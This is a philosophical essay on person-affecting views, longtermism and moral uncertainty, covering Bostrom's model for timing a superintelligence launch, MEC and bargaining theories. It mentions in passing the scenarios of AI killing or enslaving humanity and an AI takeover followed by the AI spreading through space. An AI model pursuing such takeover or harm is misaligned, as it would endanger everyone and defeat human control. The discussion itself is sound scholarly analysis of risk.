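The prospect of longer lives can also be a reason to take risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch an AI far more capable than humans if only existing people count. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die each day we wait.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence works as hoped, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* can be as high as 97%. This threshold depends heavily on how long people would live. If success increased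 life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, it would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows safety research to reduce the risk over time. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m₁* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk declines. Expected life-years are highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to (*m₀* − *m₁*)/(*m₀* + *r*). Until then, the safety gained by waiting outweighs the deaths in the meantime. His formula gives these results:

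| Initial risk | Yearly reduction in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | None | 20% |
| 50% | 1% | None | 50% |
| 50% | 5% | 9 years | 32% |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 4 years | 3% |
| 80% | 5% | 18 years | 32% |

If research makes little progress, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile. If it makes very fast progress, a short wait is enough.

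More complicated versions allow for impatience, better lives after the launch and the possibility that each extra year is worth less than the one before. They also assume that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. For many parameter settings, the best strategy is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier date, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom does not draw policy conclusions, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

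He also told critics in an online reply that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance was correct or that he would accept it all things considered. A preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that other important factors affect which timeline would be best.

The main criticism is that the choice of moral view largely determines the answer. If only existing people count, and only AI can let them live for centuries, the conclusion that they should accept a large gamble on AI is unsurprising. A critic on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that philosophers often work out the implications of theories they do not hold, and that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations.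 The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Another reader noted that Bostrom's simplest model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises and leaves out how gains and losses are distributed. For longtermists, the two cases also differ because survivors in the second could rebuild. Presentists can't appeal to that difference because they don't count later generations.

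The possibility of very long lives strengthens the case for safety from asteroids, pandemics and AI, but with AI it also strengthens the case against delay. In Bostrom's model, if the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, people who count only the living would launch AI after 9 years, at a risk of 32%. Getting the risk down to 1% would take another 67 years, by which time more than four-fifths of the people alive today would have died. A totalist who expects humanity to last a million years would accept that wait. So Shulman is right that the stakes can be enormous on person-affecting views, but these views need not lead to the same choices as longtermism.

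Bostrom's problem becomes stranger under Epicureanism, which holds that neither dying early nor living longer matters to the person concerned. Only quality of life then counts, so a launch that would either make people happier or kill them painlessly would seem worth attempting at almost any level of risk, unless it violated a duty not to endanger people.

### Bad futures that people survive

Malde argued that neutrality leaves longtermists with plenty to do, because they can try to make the future better instead of ensuring that it has people in it. His examples include mitigating climate change, improving institutions and preventing AI from enslaving humanity for as long as the universe is habitable. He set the non-identity problem aside as probably solvable.

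In reply, Plant acknowledged that some person-affecting views imply that we cannot make the future better for anyone, and that philosophers usually treat this as a decisive reason to reject those views. He suspected that they reject them too quickly.

Whether Malde is right depends on the kind of person-affecting view. The table compares three bad outcomes with a great future, counting only people whose existence depends on our choice. The first two bad outcomes contain as many people as the great future. A narrow view does not treat different possible people as counterparts.

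| View | Mediocre but worthwhile lives | Miserable lives | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, narrow | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Asymmetric, narrow | No loss | Large loss | No loss |
| Wide | Loss | Large loss | No loss |
| Total view | Loss | Large loss | Large loss |

Malde's claim holds fully on a wide view, where improving the future could be a huge priority even though ensuring that humanity has a future is not. It fails on the symmetric view Plant leans towards. On that view, a million years of slavery would be bad for the people alive when it began, but the misery of the generations born into it would not make the outcome any worse. Malde suggested that the non-identity problem rarely causes trouble when lives are worse than nothing, but that is true only if such lives count against an outcome. Life extension would make some difference on the symmetric view, because people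 alive today could then be among the victims for centuries.

An asymmetric view has a different difficulty. It counts future misery but not future happiness, so a long future brings risks without any compensating benefit. One reader of Lewis's essay concluded that someone really committed to this view should want extinction to become more likely. Some philosophers avoid this by letting happy lives offset miserable ones, while denying that happy lives are a reason to create people. Michael St Jules, who leans towards an asymmetric view, drew a milder conclusion at the online event that Tremlett (2025) announced in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. He argued that preventing extinction saves billions of existing people, but that if humanity survives there could be vastly more descendants whose lives might go badly, so it seems better to focus on those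 descendants.

Longtermists have also moved in this direction. Hutchinson (2026) observes in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that they now worry more about outcomes such as a small group using AI to seize power. She suggests that aligning AI with human goals looks more promising than it once did, that AI is advancing slowly enough for people to plan to take control of it but too fast for governments to adapt, and that American governance has deteriorated. But she is unsure how far the shift is justified, because few attempts to shape the distant future have lasted, whereas extinction is permanent.

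MacAskill replied that extinction in the sense relevant to longtermism is very unlikely. He put the chance that an event by 2100 would stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars at below 1%, and the chance that one would meaningfully change the long-term value of civilization at above 50%, though he thought fewer of these effects would be predictable. He thought humans would probably survive an AI takeover, and that if they did not, the AI would still spread through space. *Beyond Existential Risk* likewise defines existential risk in terms of the extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, not of humans specifically.

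These figures are a poor guide to the present generation's chances. If AI killed every human and then colonized the galaxy, life from Earth would still have spread into space, but on a person-affecting view with an ordinary account of death, everyone who counts would have lost the rest of their life. The shift also changes which of Plant's objections matters most. If longtermists no longer aim mainly to bring more people into existence, neutrality is less of a problem for them. But they still want future lives to be better, and almost all of those lives will belong to people whose existence depends on what we do. They therefore need an answer to the non-identity problem, which a wide view or the total view would provide.

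Another of Plant's arguments does not depend on population ethics. In his review, he points out that we already have reason to care about MacAskill's practical priorities, including AI, pandemics and war. GPT-4 came out between the book's publication and the review, and Plant thought it had made advanced AI "a very present concern". He doubts that near-term and long-term priorities would differ radically, because we cannot see far ahead and MacAskill recommends actions that seem robustly good now.

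He is largely right about which problems deserve attention. The risk of extinction in the next few decades is substantial enough that people can want safer AI without counting future generations. Hutchinson also notes that pausing AI development or protecting whistleblowers at AI companies could reduce the risks of both extinction and tyranny. But people who agree that AI safety matters can still disagree about how much to spend on it or how long to wait before launching AI. In Bostrom's example, a government that counted only living people would launch at a risk of 32%, while one that gave future generations equal weight would wait decades longer.

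## Whether moral uncertainty restores the priority of the long term

Someone can find Plant's arguments convincing without being certain of them. Plant himself has doubts, and he relies on them to decide against creating miserable lives. Longtermists reply that such doubt restores the priority of the long term. Even a small credence (degree of belief) in the total view can settle the choice, because so much is at stake if that view is true.

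### Small credences and large stakes

The reply relies on a rule called maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it on a given moral theory. To apply MEC, you multiply an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by your credence in that theory, add up the results, and pick the option with the highest total. This is how people usually evaluate gambles, with moral theories in place of possible outcomes.

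Suppose a dollar spent on reducing extinction risk is worth 300 on the total view and nothing on a person-affecting view, while a dollar spent on poverty is worth 1 on both. If your credence in the total view is *p*, the extinction dollar has an expected choiceworthiness of 300*p* and the poverty dollar has 1. Under maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), extinction risk is therefore the better choice once *p* passes 1 in 300. Even someone who is 99% sure that creating happy people has no value should, under MEC, give everything to extinction work, because its expected choiceworthiness is three times as high.

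Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, reach a similar threshold from rough estimates about the world. They suppose that humanity will last another million years, with seven billion new people every century, and that the present generation can lower the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing. This sacrifice uses up as much wellbeing as 7 million lives contain and adds 700 million future lives in expectation. On the total view, the net gain is equivalent to 693 million lives, which is 99 times the loss of 7 million on a person-affecting view. If you divide your credence between these two theories, MEC therefore implies that you should make the sacrifice if your credence in the total view is above 1%.

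For settling other planets, their threshold is about 1 in 100 million. They imagine 100,000 settlements that each last 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. In return, people on Earth give up 10% of their quality of life for a century.

If the possible future population is large enough, any credence above zero in the total view restores the priority of the long term. Presentists and necessitarians oppose the sacrifice because existing people lose by it, and that loss stays the same however many people might come later, while the value of the sacrifice on the total view grows without limit. Credence in hybrid views, which give new lives a small weight, also favours the sacrifice. Credence in critical-level views counts against it only if the critical level is high. Greaves and Ord show that someone with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical-level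 view should act as if they had 50% credence in a view with a fifth of that critical level.

### Whether the theories share a scale

The threshold of 1 in 300 assumes that a unit of value on one theory equals a unit on the other. A natural way to match the total view with a person-affecting view is to give a benefit to an existing person the same value on both. Both views imply that such a benefit is good, and they differ only about who else counts. Greaves and Ord match the units this way in their calculations.

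Another method gives each theory equal weight by equalizing the gap between its best and worst options. In the example, the gap is 299 on the total view and 1 on the person-affecting view. With the gaps equalized, MEC favours whichever theory has more than half your credence, so the threshold rises from 1 in 300 to 1 in 2. Greaves and Ord accept that the total view may not prevail in practice on methods of this kind. Some philosophers also deny that units are comparable across theories, in which case MEC gives no answer.

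The natural match seems reasonable here because the two theories are alike. But Plant's own theory may not fit into the calculation. Greaves and Ord leave out theories on which some outcomes are incomparable or betterness is cyclical, and Plant's replies to his critics commit him to one or the other. If creating a person is incomparable with not creating them, there is no number to multiply by his credence. This limits what Greaves and Ord have proved, but it is a weak defence of Plant, since a theory hardly deserves more influence because it ranks fewer outcomes.

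### Dividing the money between theories

Plant rejects MEC itself. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) defends an alternative called internal bargaining. You imagine a delegate for each theory who is certain that it is true, and you give each delegate a share of your money and time equal to your credence in their theory. The delegates can make deals with each other, but they don't have to. You do whatever they would settle on.

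In his main example, "Poverty or Robots", you have 60% credence in a total utilitarian theory, on which the priority is preventing existential risks such as unsafe AI, and 40% in a person-affecting view, on which the priority is global poverty. On the utilitarian theory, money for poverty does some good, but hundreds of times less than money for existential risk. Under maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), the whole budget goes to existential risk. The same happens if you follow the theory you find most likely, a rule known as "my favourite theory". In internal bargaining, each theory's delegate controls a share of the budget proportional to your credence in that theory. Neither delegate can offer the other a better deal than spending their own share, so 60% goes to existential risk and 40% to poverty.

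With 1% credence in the utilitarian theory, MEC would still give all the money to reducing existential risk, whereas bargaining would give it 1%. Plant concedes that even people who are sceptical of longtermism should spend something on the long term, and says longtermists "may consider this a victory of sorts". The share depends on facts as well as credences. If the person-affecting delegate thinks AI safety is the best way to protect people alive today, the two delegates agree and all the money goes to AI safety.

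### Fanaticism

Plant objects to MEC mainly because it is fanatical, meaning that a theory you barely believe can determine your choice if the stakes on that theory are enormous. MEC's defenders reply that ordinary expected utility theory has the same feature, and that if we accept fanaticism when we are uncertain about facts, we should accept it when we are uncertain about morality.

Plant tries to separate the two with a pair of cases. In "Lives", you can save one person for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. In "Life or Soul", you can save one person for certain or convert someone to a religion that you think has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. If it is true, the conversion is worth as much as saving a billion lives. The long shot has an expected value of 1,000 lives in both cases. But Plant thinks it is reasonable to take the long shot in "Lives" and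 a mistake to take it in "Life or Soul", where you would almost certainly achieve something worthless.

This is not a clean example of moral uncertainty, because whether a religion's claims about souls are true is largely a question of fact. In a better version, you could either save one existing person or create a billion happy people, and you have a one-in-a-million credence that creating happy people has any value. Many people would probably still save the existing person, which supports Plant. But few people who have studied population ethics could justify a credence that low.

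Greaves and Ord make this point to defend their result. They agree that expected value seems to give the wrong answer when a mugger promises you an astronomical reward for your wallet, but it gives the right answer about home insurance, even though the chance of ever making a claim may be below 1%. They think a serious inquirer should have at least about 1% credence in the total view, given how many experts accept it and how many problems its rivals have, so following it resembles buying insurance. They are less comfortable with MEC's other implication that even a tiny credence in the total view can commit you to acting as if something close to the repugnant conclusion were true. They say it would not be unreasonable to reject MEC because of such results.

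Internal bargaining also limits only one kind of fanaticism. It restricts how much money a delegate has, but does not stop them from spending it on something very unlikely to work. In Thornley's example, the donor lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten quadrillion. A total-view delegate who maximizes expected value will spend their whole share on a chance that small.

### What happens if the talks fail

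Plant developed the idea further with the philosophers Patrick Kaczmarek and Harry Lloyd. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call their version Moral Marketplace Theory. It starts from a fallback, which is what happens if the delegates reach no agreement. In their version, each delegate then spends their own share as they like. If a deal would make both better off than that, they choose the one that maximizes the product of their gains:

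(value of the deal to A − value of the fallback to A) × (value of the deal to B − value of the fallback to B)

This is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate it with a donor, Jane, who is torn equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. The utilitarian delegate gives a fertility programme 10 points and a contraception programme −10, and the anti-natalist does the reverse. Both give bed nets 3. If each delegate spends half the money on their favourite programme, the effects cancel out and both score 0. If they spend it all on bed nets, both score 3, so they agree to do that.

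The delegates don't need a common unit of value. If you multiply all of one delegate's scores by a million, every product also becomes a million times larger, so the same deal is still best. This avoids MEC's problem of comparing units, and a delegate gains no influence merely because their theory uses a larger scale.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, had already applied Nash's solution to moral theories, each represented by a delegate. In their model, credences serve as exponents on the delegates' gains, so they determine bargaining power rather than who owns what. With credences of 60% and 40%, the delegates maximize *A*⁰·⁶ × *B*⁰·⁴, where *A* and *B* are their gains over the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave the fallback open. The options they consider are doing nothing, choosing one delegate at random to decide, and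 a point where each delegate gets their worst available result.

The choice of fallback can matter a great deal. Suppose the person-affecting delegate values extinction work half as much as poverty work, because it might save people who are alive now. The total-view delegate still values it 300 times as much. If a share *x* of the money goes to extinction work, the total-view delegate gets 300*x* + (1 − *x*) and the person-affecting delegate gets 0.5*x* + (1 − *x*). The table gives the share of the budget that goes to extinction work, using Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula for the two bargaining columns:

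| Credence in the total view | MEC | Bargaining: nobody spends anything if talks fail | Bargaining: each side spends its own share if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 30% | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

If nobody spends anything when talks fail, the fallback is worth zero to both delegates. The person-affecting delegate then gains from reducing extinction risk too, and with 60% credence in the total view, all the money goes to reducing that risk. If each delegate can spend its own share when talks fail, the person-affecting delegate already has 40% for poverty. Moving money in either direction would make one delegate worse off, so the split stays at 60/40. The two fallbacks give almost the same answer only if the person-affecting delegate sees no value in reducing extinction risk.

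Bargaining can even be fanatical if the outcome of failing to agree is bad enough. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a theory you hardly believe can determine the choice when failing to agree would be terrible according to the theory you find likely, but barely worse than losing according to the other. The likely theory's delegate will then accept almost anything to get an agreement.

Kaczmarek and colleagues justify their fallback by comparing the delegates to people in a market, who own their goods before they trade. That is a principled reason, but it assumes the proportional split from the start. A reader of Plant's 2022 essay objected that a theory of moral uncertainty should derive the split, not assume it. Plant replied that it seems natural that if you are 80% confident in a theory, it gets 80% of your resources. Many people would agree, but the bargaining model offers no further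 argument to someone who doubts that money should be divided in proportion to credence. It mainly explains when to depart from a proportional split.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of MEC. One reason was that Nash bargaining treats splitting money 60/40 between two causes as no better than a lottery with a 60% chance of giving it all to one and a 40% chance of giving it all to the other. People who like to divide their donations would rarely be just as happy with the lottery. In the published version, as quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, they judge the bargaining approach neither obviously superior to MEC nor clearly inferior.

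### Choices that money cannot split

A donor can divide a budget, but many decisions about the long term are all or nothing, such as whether a government should ban a dangerous experiment. For such cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a lottery in which each delegate's chance of making the decision equals the credence in their theory. The delegates can still make deals before the draw. If they don't agree on a single option, the decision-maker can either hold the lottery or choose the option most likely to win it.

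They test this on a case in which pushing a man in front of a trolley would save two other people. You have 10% credence in a theory that requires you to push him and 90% in one that forbids it. The first method leaves a 10% chance that you kill him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Under the second method, you leave him alone. But when there are only two options and no deal is possible, the second method follows the theory with more credence, however much is at stake on the other. A person who is 51% confident in a person-affecting view would ignore the long-term future entirely in that decision. Plant criticizes "my favourite theory" for the same insensitivity to stakes.

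If delegates representing different moral theories can bargain over several choices at once, how much each theory has at stake affects the outcome again. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to extinction prevention. The utilitarian delegate slightly prefers killing the one but cares much more about where the money goes. The common-sense delegate slightly prefers helping the homeless but cares much more about not killing. If they negotiate over both choices together, each gives way on the issue that matters less to them, so Jenny kills nobody and gives the whole $1 million to extinction prevention. If they negotiate over each choice separately, they have nothing to trade, and both have equal influence over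 each decision.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this an objection to bargaining, because its recommendation depends on which choices you group together, and they see no principled way to group them except by planning your whole life at once. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that you should group all the choices you can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both matters together, so they accept that she should give all the money to extinction prevention.

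That reply weakens Plant's case against longtermism. Jenny is only 50% confident in the total view, yet her entire budget goes to the long term. Total-view delegates care so much about the future that they should be willing to give way on almost everything else, from diet to promises, in exchange for more money. In Plant's milder example, someone with 40% credence in a theory that prioritizes existential risk chooses a career in international development and gives considerably more of their donations to AI safety. So a 60/40 split of credence leads to a 60/40 split of donations only if the delegates have nothing else to trade.

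### The value of moral learning

Bargaining also has trouble explaining why we should study ethics. Further study could change your mind, and one of the delegates could then lose resources, so the delegates have a reason to oppose it. Suppose you are equally confident in the two theories from the first example, one of which values extinction work at 300 and the other at nothing, and an oracle offers, for a small fee, to tell you which is true. If each delegate sees an even chance of losing everything, both may refuse to pay.

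One reader of Plant's essay replied that this misunderstands the delegates. Each is certain of their own theory, so each should expect the oracle to confirm it and should be eager to pay. This reply solves the original problem but creates another. Each delegate has half the budget and expects to get all of it, so both would agree to pay a fee of almost half the budget.

MEC has the opposite problem. Without the oracle, you would put everything into extinction work, with an expected value of 150 per dollar. With the oracle, you would switch to poverty if the person-affecting view were true, which raises the expected value only to 150.5. The oracle's answer is therefore worth at most 0.3% of your budget, even though it has a 50% chance of changing how you spend every dollar. Plant leaves moral learning as an open question for his approach, but MEC does not clearly handle it better in this case.

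### Use by donors

The research organization Rethink Priorities has turned several of these methods into software. In its *Moral Parliament Tool*, users choose how many delegates to give each worldview, and the delegates then divide money among charitable projects. The available methods include MEC, "my favourite theory", Nash bargaining and a proportional method labelled "Moral Marketplace". In May 2026, the organization also launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations between global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks (Rethink Priorities 2026). The fund's model includes different attitudes to risk and the future, and ways of combining ethical views.

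According to Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization*, methods for handling moral uncertainty "profoundly disagree" even when applied to the same beliefs and facts. The choice of method may matter more than the choice of moral theory, especially for people who spread their credence thinly across theories. In the table above, a donor with 10% credence in the total view gives extinction work 10%, 20% or 100% of the budget, depending only on the method.

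Under a proportional method, the result also depends on how the theories are listed. Suppose a model gives equal credence to ten theories, one of which is a person-affecting view of Plant's kind. That view controls 10% of the money. If the modeller adds two more versions of it and keeps the credences equal, their combined share rises to 25%, even though there is no new argument for the view. To avoid this, the modeller has to decide how much credence the whole family of views deserves before dividing it among the versions. Under MEC, with the stakes in the first example, the change would make no difference, because the total view would direct the entire budget even as one theory among twelve.
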